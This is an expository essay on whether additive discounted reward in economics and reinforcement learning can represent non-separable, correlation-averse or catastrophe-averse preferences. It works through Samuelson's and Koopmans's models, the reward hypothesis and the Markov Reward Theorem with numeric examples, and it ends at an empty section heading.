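# Whether additive discounted reward can express non-separable or catastrophe-averse preferences

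## What an additive discounted objective assumes

An additive discounted objective values a course of events by assigning a number to each period, shrinking later numbers by a fixed proportion for every period of delay, and adding them up. Economists have modelled choices between present and future this way since the 1930s. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from numerical rewards, usually uses the same kind of objective. The form is convenient, but it limits which preferences one can express. A person may prefer a steady life to one of highs and lows, or fear a run of bad years more than the same bad years scattered among good ones, and it is not obvious that any choice of numbers would give a sum that matches her preferences. Whether that matters, and whether an agent that ought to avoid disasters needs something other than a sum, depends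 first on what the sum assumes.

### Discounted utility and the return

Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted-utility model in a five-page article in 1937. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the model and the evidence on it, start from a consumption profile (c₀, c₁, …, c_T), a list of what a person consumes in each period from now to the last one, T. With the present as period 0, the profile's value to her is

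U = u(c₀) + D(1)u(c₁) + D(2)u(c₂) + … + D(T)u(c_T), where D(k) = 1/(1 + ρ)^k.

The function u turns consumption in a period into utility in that period, and ρ is her discount rate. If ρ is about 0.11, each period counts roughly 0.9 times as much as the one before. Samuelson himself thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Economists adopted the model anyway, and its standing rose when Tjalling Koopmans derived it from axioms in 1960.

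The counterpart in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes. At each time step, an agent observes the state, a description of its situation, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single number, and enters a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

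One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1, and if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is

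G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. (The chapter's own name for γ is "discount rate", which in economics means ρ.)

The two formulas are the same sum if γ = 1/(1 + ρ), R₁ = u(c₀), R₂ = u(c₁) and so on. The reward indices are one higher only because each reward arrives one step after the action that produced it. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) describes Samuelson's model as a weighted sum of rewards that is widely used in both economics and computer science. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) places Koopmans's axioms among the forerunners of its theory of what a learning agent should maximise.

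Economists often interpret u as the well-being a person experiences in a period, whereas a reward is a signal that a designer chooses to tell the agent what to achieve. The algebra does not settle whether such signals can express every goal, a claim known as the "reward hypothesis". The state is also more flexible than consumption, because a designer can include a record of earlier events in it.

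### Independence between periods

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) examines what a Markov decision process assumes about preferences when it values a trajectory (one course of events) by the sum of its rewards. Frederick and colleagues separate two assumptions in the economists' version of the formula.

Utility independence is the assumption that the value of a sequence is the discounted sum of its per-period utilities, so the pattern of utility over time matters only through discounting. It rules out preferring a flat profile of utility to a fluctuating one with the same discounted total. With a discount factor of 0.9, a four-period life that alternates between utilities of 10 and 0, beginning with 10, has a discounted total of 10 + 8.1 = 18.1. A life with a utility of about 5.26 in every period has the same total, so the two rank equally. Somebody who would give up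 even a little utility to have the steady life does not have preferences of this form.

According to Frederick and colleagues, economists have rarely discussed or challenged this assumption. They add in a footnote that it has meaning only if u literally represents the well-being a person experiences in the period. If the per-period numbers are chosen only to make the sum fit a person's choices, nobody can observe ups and downs in utility apart from those choices, so any objection has to concern outcomes such as dinners, incomes or cans collected. Rewards are also numbers of this kind, unless the designer has tied them to something measurable.

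Consumption independence is the assumption that the rate at which a person would trade consumption in one period for consumption in another does not depend on what she consumes in any third period. Under this assumption, whether she prefers an Italian or a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on whether she had Italian last night or expects to have it tomorrow. In the formula, last night's dinner adds the same term to both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, which reports experimental evidence against the assumption, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) state it for whole sequences, saying that when two sequences differ in only two periods, preference between them does not depend on what they share in the other periods.

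Neither Samuelson nor Koopmans defended consumption independence as realistic. Samuelson wrote in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday and would drink tomorrow could be expected to affect his choice today between wine and milk. Koopmans saw no clear reason why goods should not complement each other across periods.

The independence axiom of expected-utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, does not justify assuming that preferences are separable over time. The axiom concerns mutually exclusive outcomes. If two gambles share a branch, that branch should not affect the choice between them, because a person who ends up on another branch never experiences it. But last night's dinner and tonight's both happen to the same person. As Frederick and colleagues stress, the two conditions are analogous in form but fundamentally different in content, and a person can accept the axiom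 while caring a great deal about what they ate yesterday.

Utility independence can also hold without consumption independence, and vice versa. A diner who tires of Italian food violates consumption independence, but she may still judge a week by adding up her enjoyment of each evening, as long as that enjoyment reflects the earlier meals. Another diner may enjoy each meal regardless of the others but still want her enjoyment to be even across the week, which violates utility independence.

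### The multiattribute terms

Multiattribute utility theory, which studies preferences over outcomes with several features, has a much weaker condition that is also called "utility independence". The paper *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* introduced it. In the definition that Keeney (1976) uses in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, an attribute satisfies the condition if a person's ranking of lotteries over that attribute stays the same whatever fixed levels the other attributes have. If each period is an attribute, a person's ranking of gambles on this year's income must not depend on the known level of next year's income. A discounted sum satisfies this condition, but so does a product of positive per-period utilities, which values a life very differently. In the literature on discounting, the term has the stronger meaning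 that Frederick and colleagues give it.

Keeney also defines a riskless version, preferential independence, which covers only the ranking of sure outcomes. His lottery condition implies it, but the reverse need not hold. Consumption independence is also a riskless condition, so even if a person satisfies it fully, a sum may not be able to represent their preferences over gambles on sequences.

A sum of functions, one for each attribute, represents a person's preferences over lotteries exactly when those preferences are additively independent. Bacchus and Grove (2013) state this theorem in *Graphical models for preference and utility*. They call preferences additively independent if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute, taken alone, the same probabilities, however the attributes are combined. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* had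 earlier proposed defining additivity through hypothetical gambles.

Their example has two attributes, health and wealth. The agent's utility is 5 if it is healthy and wealthy, 2 if only healthy, 1 if only wealthy, and 0 if neither. With either attribute held fixed, the agent prefers the gamble with the better chance of the other, so Keeney's condition holds for each attribute. A lottery in which all four combinations are equally likely has an expected utility of (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2. A lottery that gives the agent both or neither with equal probability has an expected utility of (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. The agent prefers the second lottery even though both give a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so additive independence fails.

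### A coin over two periods

The same comparison works with time in place of health and wealth. Suppose there are two periods, each worth either 10 or 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. A fair coin decides which sequence occurs.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting coin | (10, 0), worth 10 | (0, 10), worth 9 | 9.5 |
| All-or-nothing coin | (10, 10), worth 19 | (0, 0), worth 0 | 9.5 |

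The offsetting coin guarantees exactly one good period, while the all-or-nothing coin gives an even chance of two good periods or none. An agent with an additive objective is indifferent between them for any discount factor γ. The offsetting coin is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10γ = 5(1 + γ), and the all-or-nothing coin is worth ½ × (10 + 10γ) + ½ × 0 = 5(1 + γ).

The two tie because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are linked. The calculation uses only each period's chances, and both coins give each period a 50% chance of 10.

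The same holds for a policy in a Markov decision process of any size. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives the lifetime value of a policy as (I − βP)⁻¹r, where β is the discount factor, r lists the expected reward in each state under that policy, and P holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. This expands to r + βPr + β²P²r + …, where each term uses only the state probabilities at one step, so dependence between states at different steps affects the value only through those single-step probabilities.

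We can also see the tie from the second period, when the first reward is a constant and drops out of every comparison. Suppose the agent can now exchange an even chance of 10 or 0 for a sure 4. The gamble has an expected value of 5, so the agent keeps it whether the first period went well or badly. Someone who dreads two zeros in a row might well take the sure 4 after a zero and gamble after a 10. No discounted sum produces that pattern as long as each period's reward depends only on what happens in that period.

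Additivity over sure sequences does not guarantee a tie between the two coins. A person could rank sure sequences by their discounted total but judge gambles by the expected square root of that total. Because the square root rises with the total, she still ranks sure sequences additively and satisfies consumption independence. But the offsetting coin scores (√10 + √9)/2, about 3.08, and the all-or-nothing coin scores √19/2, about 2.18, so she strongly prefers the offsetting coin.

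### Why a concave utility function leaves the tie in place

Economists already model risk aversion with a concave u, under which each further unit of consumption adds less utility than the last. If u(c) = √c, and a good period brings 100 units and a bad one brings none, the utilities are 10 and 0, as before.

This person is cautious within a single period. An even chance of 100 units or nothing has an expected utility of 5, and so does a sure 25 units, so she prefers any sure amount above 25 to the gamble, even though the gamble averages 50. She also likes to spread a known quantity over time. Receiving 50 units in each period gives her a discounted utility of about 7.07 × 1.9 = 13.4, against 10 for 100 units now and nothing later. Frederick and colleagues consider the assumption of a concave u strongly justified because people do spread their consumption.

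However, she is still indifferent between the two coins, because both are worth ½(1 + γ)(u(100) + u(0)) for any function u. More curvature in u changes how bad a zero is compared with a middling period, but it cannot make a zero worse when it follows another zero.

*Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* treats this as a distinct type of risk aversion that appears only when outcomes have several attributes. Of the three kinds of separable utility function the paper characterises, only the "negative multiplicative" form has it, and the additive form does not. Here the square root applies to each period before summing, whereas in the earlier example it applied to the total.

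### Four senses of catastrophe aversion

Loosely, a catastrophe-averse preference gives a rare and very bad outcome more weight than its probability times its ordinary disutility. There are at least four ways to do this, and they require very different properties of the objective.

The most modest form of catastrophe aversion is to assign one outcome a very low value. If a rescue takes the robot about as long as collecting three cans, a reward of −3 accounts for the lost time. A designer who especially wants to avoid rescues can set the reward to −300 instead, since an additive objective allows any finite reward. Leaving discounting aside, the agent's aversion is still strictly proportional to the probability of a rescue, so it treats a 1% chance like a sure loss of 3 and a 2% chance like a sure loss of 6.

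Aversion to losses that accumulate is different, because no single period has to be a disaster. A farmer may be able to bear one failed harvest but be ruined by two in a row. A person with this attitude, usually called correlation aversion, prefers the offsetting coin to the all-or-nothing coin. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) defines it for choices over time. Starting from a lottery whose periods are independent and identically distributed, a correlation-averse person dislikes any change that makes the periods more correlated. The preferences that the paper studies include a function φ in addition to the per-period utility u and the discount factor, and the shape of φ determines whether a person is correlation-averse. A sum of per-period utilities has no φ and values the two coins equally, so it cannot express correlation aversion.

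An agent can also limit the probability of disaster by maximising its expected return only among policies that keep that probability at or below, say, 10%. Suppose policy A has an expected return of 10 and no chance of disaster, while policy B has an expected return of 14 and a 20% chance of disaster. The limit excludes B, so the agent chooses A. But a coin toss between A and B has an expected return of 12 and a 10% chance of disaster, so the limit permits it and the agent prefers it to both A and B. Expected-utility theory rules out this preference, because the value of a mixture must lie between the values of the things mixed. A hard limit of this kind therefore conflicts with every expected-utility function, additive or not.

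If avoiding disaster has absolute priority, any reduction in its probability outweighs any gain in return. A policy with a return of 0 then ranks above one with a return of 1,000 whose chance of disaster is higher by one in a million. Again leaving discounting aside, a penalty inside the sum would have to exceed a billion to reproduce that ranking. With the same returns, a smaller difference in probability would require a larger penalty, so no finite penalty works for every possible pair of policies. If the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, though, their probabilities of disaster have a smallest nonzero difference, and some finite penalty is large enough.

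## The case that a sum of rewards is enough

The best-known defence of the additive objective is the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed that it makes good sense to regard every goal or purpose as maximising an expected sum of rewards. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates the proposal to 2004.

In everyday speech, a goal is more like grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that the textbook also uses the word this way. The two senses are compatible if rewards steer an agent towards such accomplishments. On this view, evolution shaped the internal signals that make reaching for the spoon worthwhile to people.

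In 2021 Sutton joined David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup in making a bolder claim. Their paper *Reward is enough* proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, language, social intelligence and generalisation, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel's reward might measure how long it survives, and a kitchen robot's might measure how healthily its user eats. *Scalar reward is not enough*, by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), quotes the paper at length and disputes it. In one quoted passage, Silver and his co-authors hold that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and risk-averse utilities. Silver and his co-authors regard methods built for several objectives or for risk as solutions to special cases, which usually do not generalise, whereas a solution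 to the general problem also covers the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues see the single reward as the special case, because an agent that can handle several rewards can also handle one.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and Sutton said nearly the same in a 2021 interview on AIhub. On this definition, if every goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards, then building AI requires only building an agent that maximises such sums well enough. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) draw that inference in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and then work out when the premise about goals holds.

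### Goals as rankings of histories

Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) remarks. Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a ranking of histories, where a history is a finite record of what an agent observed and did at each step. The ranking also covers lotteries over histories, because both the world and the agent may behave randomly. It does not refer to the environment, which only limits which histories can occur. They could have ranked policies instead, but they worry that pursuing such a goal would require too little intelligence, because an agent whose goal was to follow a certain policy would only have to execute it.

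One policy is at least as good as another, on their account, if its lottery over histories ranks at least as high from some number of steps onwards. Suppose there is no discounting, and policy A earns 1 per step while policy B earns 5 at the outset and 0.9 per step. B leads for 49 steps, the two draw level at 50, and A leads for ever after, so A is the better policy. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe this as a natural way to compare policies that never stop, but just one choice among several. (David Abel is also an author of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.)

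### The expected-utility axioms

The argument starts from the four axioms of expected-utility theory, which Bowling and colleagues illustrate with fruit and chocolate.

Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Being equally happy with an apple or a banana counts as indifference, but being unable to compare them violates the axiom. Completeness is harder to accept for values such as justice and mercy, which the philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed as possibly incomparable.

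Transitivity rules out cycles. If the agent likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, it must like the apple at least as much as the chocolate.

Independence requires that an outcome two gambles share, with the same probability, not affect which gamble an agent prefers. For example, two coins with the same bias both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other gives a banana. An agent that prefers apples to bananas must prefer the coin that gives the apple, however biased the two coins are.

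Continuity requires that if the agent ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as a sure banana. If their utilities are 10, 6 and 0, for example, the gamble needs a 60% chance of the apple. If a disaster replaces the chocolate, the agent must accept some positive chance of disaster to try for the apple instead of taking the banana. Someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding disaster therefore rejects this axiom.

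John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies all four axioms exactly when the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. The preference determines u except for its zero point and unit. Here u assigns a number to a whole history, and none of the axioms requires that number to be a sum over periods.

### Reward as a change in utility

These four axioms are nevertheless enough to produce a sum. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t, taken after a history h, as the change that the step makes to the utility of the whole history:

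r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

Write h₀ for the empty history and h₁, h₂ and h₃ for the history after one, two and three steps. The three rewards add up to

[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + [u(h₃) − u(h₂)] = u(h₃) − u(h₀).

Each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to the last utility minus the first. If we set the utility of the empty history to zero, the sum of rewards equals the utility of the history. This holds for every history, so the expected sum of rewards equals the expected utility for any lottery over histories.

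The construction can represent the preferences of the person who judges a gamble by the expected square root of the discounted total. Her rewards are added without further discounting, because her utility already includes the discount. With periods worth 10 or 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, her rewards are as follows.

| Sequence | First reward | Second reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 3.16 | 1.20 | 4.36 |
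| (10, 0) | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 |
| (0, 10) | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A good second period brings her a reward of 3 after a bad first period but only 1.2 after a good one. The expected sum of rewards for each coin therefore matches her earlier score for it, and the offsetting coin scores higher, so a sum of rewards expresses her correlation aversion.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same device to write any reward for a complete sequence as a sum of differences between successive steps. It assumes that the representation of each partial sequence identifies everything that came before.

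Bowling and colleagues say that under the four axioms the reward hypothesis holds "trivially", but the reward may depend on the entire past. An agent cannot in general work out such a reward from what it has just observed, and both the agent and an outside observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it at all. If "sum of rewards" allows for rewards like these, the hypothesis amounts to little more than expected-utility theory applied to histories. The more demanding version requires a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

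### Temporal γ-indifference

For a Markov reward Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let t·A be the lottery in which t happens first and the lottery A follows. The idea is that placing the same step before two lotteries scales the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t). This factor lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step, but not on what follows it. In terms of utility,

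u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

An axiom about preferences cannot refer to utilities, so the strength of a preference has to show up in choices between lotteries. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + γ(t) gives

[u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B)] / [1 + γ(t)] = [u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)] / [1 + γ(t)].

The weights on each side now add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a lottery, and the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the two lotteries.

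For the can-collecting robot, let t be a step spent waiting, with γ(t) = 0.9, let A be finding a can, and let B be finding nothing. In the first lottery, the robot has a 52.6% chance of waiting and then finding a can, and otherwise finds nothing immediately. In the second, it has a 52.6% chance of waiting and then finding nothing, and otherwise finds a can immediately. The robot is equally likely to wait in both, so the value of waiting itself cancels out. The remaining comparison is between a 52.6% chance of a delayed can and a 47.4% chance of an immediate one, which are equally good if the delay reduces the can's value by a tenth.

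The proof that this yields a Markov reward is short. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. Then for any history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Applying the equation again to what remains of the history gives, for three steps,

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

Conversely, if the utility has this form, r(t) cancels when comparing t·A with t·B, leaving the difference between the utilities of A and B multiplied by γ(t). Bowling and colleagues therefore prove, in their Markov Reward Theorem, that a preference satisfies the four expected-utility axioms and temporal γ-indifference exactly when a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary between transitions, represents it.

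The variable discount lets one formula cover several standard objectives. A constant γ below 1 gives the ordinary discounted return, γ = 1 throughout gives an undiscounted total, and γ = 0 at the end of an episode cuts off everything that follows. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* had already argued that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference one might consider rational. Bowling and colleagues do not address hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows.

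They also give an algorithm that recovers the rewards and discounts from an agent's preferences. It only has to compare single steps and steps taken twice in a row. Since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), the utilities of t and t·t determine the discount γ(t) whenever r(t) is not zero.

The axiom is close to memorylessness, a condition in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the ranking of two lotteries stays the same when the same step is added before both. The diner who wants Thai tonight only because she had Italian last night violates it. Together with the expected-utility axioms, memorylessness implies that each transition has a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows. Memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference if γ may exceed 1. A plain undiscounted sum requires a stronger axiom, additivity, which corresponds to γ = 1.

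### What the axiom implies for the two coins

Take γ = 1 and write G for a good period and B for a bad one. If we put a good period in front of a choice between B and G, temporal γ-indifference gives

u(GB) + u(G) = u(GG) + u(B).

If we put a bad period in front of the same choice, it gives

u(BB) + u(G) = u(BG) + u(B).

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging leaves

u(GB) + u(BG) = u(GG) + u(BB).

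Halving both sides of the equation gives the expected utility of the offsetting coin on the left and of the all-or-nothing coin on the right. So anyone who satisfies all five axioms with a discount of 1 must be indifferent between the coins. A correlation-averse person strictly prefers the offsetting coin, so she has to give up one of the axioms. If her preferences have an expected-utility form, as those of the person with the square root do, she violates temporal γ-indifference. Bowling and colleagues prove a general version of this result, a lemma that with γ = 1, exchanging the first steps of two equally likely histories makes no difference to the agent.

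The tie also holds for any constant discount below 1, but it need not hold if the discount depends on what happens. Suppose a good period has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5, and a bad period has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. Then GB and BG are each worth 10, GG is worth 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, and BB is worth 0. The offsetting coin has an expected value of 10 and the all-or-nothing coin has 7.5, so the theorem allows some correlation aversion, even with a Markov reward. But after a good period the agent gives half as much weight to everything that comes later, including a long run of bad periods, and its ranking of later gambles still cannot depend on how the first period went.

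### Keeping to a plan

One traditional argument for discounted sums is that they keep an agent from reversing its plans. Many people would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but when the hundredth day comes they take the $100. An agent with a constant daily discount factor γ never does this. Today it compares 100γ¹⁰⁰ with 110γ¹⁰¹, and on the hundredth day it compares 100 with 110γ. The second comparison is the first divided by γ¹⁰⁰, so the agent's preference doesn't change.

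Bowling and colleagues state the general requirement as an axiom called sequential consistency. An agent's preference between two continuations of a history should be the same after the history has happened as it would have been in advance, when the agent was planning for that case. They find this axiom much harder to reject than independence. Independence also implies it, because the two plans differ only in what follows that history and share every other branch.

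But consistency does not require additivity, because the person with the square root is consistent too. Given a choice in the second period between a sure 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0, she takes the sure 4 after a bad first period, because it scores √3.6, about 1.90, and the gamble scores 1.5. After a good first period she gambles, because the gamble scores about 3.76 and the sure 4 scores √13.6, about 3.69. She can announce this plan beforehand and will still want to follow it later, provided she remembers how the first period went. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has axioms that allow this. Under them, the decision-maker always agrees with their future self after the next state becomes known, but their attitudes to time and risk may depend on the full history.

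Adding temporal γ-indifference lets an agent be consistent without remembering the past. That convenience may be valuable for a machine, but it does not show that someone who cares about the past is irrational.

### Working backwards

Convenience counts for a good deal in practice. If rewards are Markov and the sum is discounted, the best value V that an agent can expect from a state s satisfies

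V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)].

Dynamic programming uses this equation to solve the problem backwards. It finds the best action in each state at the last step, uses the resulting values to find the best action in each state at the step before, and continues to the beginning. The calculation doesn't depend on how the agent reached a state, so with two possible states at each of 20 steps, it covers 40 combinations of a state and a step instead of more than a million sequences of states.

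According to Abel and Ho, much of the history of rewards has more to do with this kind of computational advantage than with what rewards can express. They also suggest that researchers may have chosen the usual way of combining rewards into values because it makes values easy to compute.

But dynamic programming also works with objectives other than the discounted sum. In their table of ways to represent goals, Abel and Ho list average reward, risk-sensitive objectives and constrained objectives as both compatible with dynamic programming and more expressive than Markov reward, although they note that average reward is harder to compute than discounted reward. Many objectives that concern the whole distribution of returns have no optimal policy that looks only at the current state, and learning policies that depend on complete histories can be intractable. *Optimizing Return Distributions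 with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) makes many of these problems tractable by adding a running record of past rewards to the state. So the computational argument favours objectives that need only a compact summary of the past, and a discounted sum with Markov rewards is the extreme case in which the original state is a sufficient summary.

### Giving a disaster a very low reward

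A defender of the sum can reply to worries about catastrophe by saying that the designer should give catastrophes a very low reward. The Markov Reward Theorem allows this because it puts no lower bound on r(t). *Reward is enough* similarly claims that a single number can represent risk-averse utilities.

The continuity axiom also gives the designer a way to set the penalty for a disaster. Suppose she is indifferent between the status quo, worth 0, and a gamble with a 99.9% chance of gaining 10 and a 0.1% chance of disaster. The disaster's reward x must then satisfy 0.999 × 10 + 0.001x = 0, so x = −9,990. If that penalty seems too small to her, her break-even probability is below 0.1%, which implies a larger penalty. On this view, when an agent takes too many risks, the fault lies in the penalty its designer chose, not in summing rewards.

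This reply works well when the disaster is a single event that the agent's state identifies, such as a robot running out of battery. It works less well for the farmer who would be ruined only by two failed harvests in a row, because she would want a failed harvest to have a very low reward only if the previous one also failed. A Markov reward can make that distinction only if the state records the previous harvest.

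### Neither affirmation nor refutation

Bowling and colleagues conclude that, given their interpretation of its terms, the reward hypothesis holds for Markov rewards if and only if preferences satisfy the five axioms. They do not count psychological evidence of human irrationality against the hypothesis, because they distinguish how people express a goal from how they behave in pursuing it. They do accept that some familiar objectives fall outside the axioms. Hard constraints can violate independence and continuity, and a penalty on the variance of the return can violate temporal γ-indifference.

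They also extend the theorem to preferences that belong to a designer rather than the agent. The designer may observe more than the agent, and the reward then has to be Markov only in what she observes. The theorem therefore applies more widely, but the agent now depends on her for a signal it might be unable to compute itself.

Readers have drawn different lessons from the result. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that accepting the hypothesis means excluding goals that are incomparable or incommensurable, and recommends staying open to other languages for describing goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls the hypothesis "axiomatically settled" and does not contest it on its own terms, but argues that open-ended evolution is a distinct kind of goal-directed behaviour. The mathematics is settled, but it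 does not establish whether reasonable goals have to satisfy the axioms. Abel and Ho, writing in September 2026, suspect that the assumptions explored so far about how values relate to preferences are "just the tip of the iceberg".

Some recent work changes the axioms or narrows their scope. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) offers an axiomatic framework for lexicographic objectives, which put one goal absolutely ahead of another and so conflict with the continuity axiom. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) keeps the expected-utility axioms but applies them only to randomness in the environment, not to the agent's own randomisation. It still derives a reward and a discount that depend on the state and action. It also allows an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varying one's actions, which would violate the independence axiom if that axiom covered the agent's own randomisation.

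## The case that additivity rules out reasonable preferences

The economists who built the discounted sum doubted that it described anybody's preferences, and each of them wrote it down for some other purpose.

*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) reconstructs how Samuelson proposed to measure utility. Samuelson imagined giving a person a lump sum to spend over a fixed period, with interest paid on whatever she had not yet spent. If she maximises a discounted sum, the utility of a little more spending at time t is proportional to e^((π − r)t), where π is her discount rate and r is the interest rate. Suppose π is five percentage points above r, and her spending falls from 100 to 90 over the first year. Then a little more spending must be worth about 5% more to her at 90 than at 100, and the rest of her spending path gives the rest of her utility curve.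 This method assumes additivity, because the inference works only if the utility of spending 90 does not depend on what she spent before.

Samuelson ended his article by warning of "serious limitations" that "almost certainly vitiate it even from a theoretical point of view". He singled out the assumption that satisfaction at each instant depends only on consumption at that instant, which is close to consumption independence, and the assumption that people maximise the discounted sum of these satisfactions, which is utility independence. He also denied that his measure had any connection with welfare. Fievet gives the example of a diner who values her first dish differently depending on whether a second will follow, a preference that additivity excludes. Samuelson treated additivity as an axiom that no observation could refute, but Fievet points out that one could test it by looking for such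 links between choices at different times.

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) aimed to show that simple postulates about an infinite future imply impatience for broad classes of consumption programmes. Frederick and colleagues say that readers largely forgot this point, and that his derivation made the discounted sum seem more legitimate than he had claimed.

These doubts show that the sum did not begin as a theory of what a reasonable person should want, so its defenders need some other argument for it. The doubts do not refute the reward hypothesis, because Samuelson's wine and milk are goods, and a reward can depend on more than the goods of one period.

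### Koopmans's axioms

Koopmans's original treatment contains some mathematical gaps. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repair them and restate the axioms for programmes that specify consumption in every period for ever. The person can rank any two programmes in the domain, and her ranking is transitive and continuous. Some change in the first period matters to her (sensitivity). Two technical conditions deal with the infinite future. The axioms that do most of the work are these:

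- Stationarity: if two programmes start with the same first period, she can drop that period and move everything else forward without changing her ranking.
- Initial-tradeoff independence: how she trades consumption today against consumption tomorrow does not depend on what comes later.

Bleichrodt and his co-authors prove that preferences satisfy all the axioms exactly when a discounted sum with a constant discount factor represents them.

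Stationarity already rules out the diner's wish for Thai after Italian, because dropping the Italian dinner changes her ranking of what follows. But stationarity does not produce a sum without initial-tradeoff independence. Suppose a person's patience depends on how well off she is. A good year has a utility of 10, and she multiplies the utility of everything after it by 0.7. A middling year has a utility of 4.8 and a multiplier of 0.85, and a bad year has a utility of 0 and a multiplier of 0.9.

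| First two years | All later years bad | All later years good |
|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 10.0 | 31.0 |
| Middling, then middling | 8.9 | 33.0 |

Whatever the first year is like, a better continuation makes the whole programme better, so she satisfies stationarity. But she prefers the good year followed by the bad one if the later years are bad, and the two middling years if the later years are good. That reversal violates initial-tradeoff independence. If we assume this axiom as well, stationarity implies the same independence for the second and third years, then the third and fourth, and so on. Because these pairs overlap, every group of periods is independent of the others, as a sum requires.

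Her utility has the form that Bowling and colleagues allow by letting the discount vary between transitions, so their theorem, unlike Koopmans's, applies to her preferences.

HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists a milder condition called non-complementarity. Under it, her ranking of first-period consumption does not depend on what follows, and her ranking of what follows does not depend on the first period. This condition is too weak to guarantee that utility is a sum, and HET Website's derivation of the discounted form also assumes additive separability. MIT's course notes *Separable Preferences* give a small counterexample in which utility is xy + x^y, where x is this year's consumption and y is next year's.

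| | y = 1 | y = 3 | y = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x = 2 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| x = 3 | 6 | 36 | 258 |

More in either year is always better, whatever happens in the other. Starting from (1, 1), raising y to 3 is as good as raising x to 2, since both give a utility of 4. Raising y to 5 is as good as raising x to 3, since both give 6. If utility were a sum of separate terms for each year, raising y from 3 to 5 would therefore add as much as raising x from 2 to 3, and (2, 5) would tie with (3, 3). But their utilities are 42 and 36, so no such sum can represent these preferences.

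The technical conditions also affect how additive discounting treats disasters. Koopmans applied his axioms to every conceivable programme, and Bleichrodt and his co-authors point out that this forces utility to be bounded, which Koopmans had not foreseen. If utility had no upper limit, it could grow fast enough in some programme to offset discounting, and that programme's value would be infinite. Their version compares only programmes with a finite discounted value, so it sets no limit on how bad a single period can be. But it still requires the sufficiently remote future to have little effect on the ranking, so a disaster of any given size hardly matters if it is far enough away.

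### Adding up utilities over lotteries

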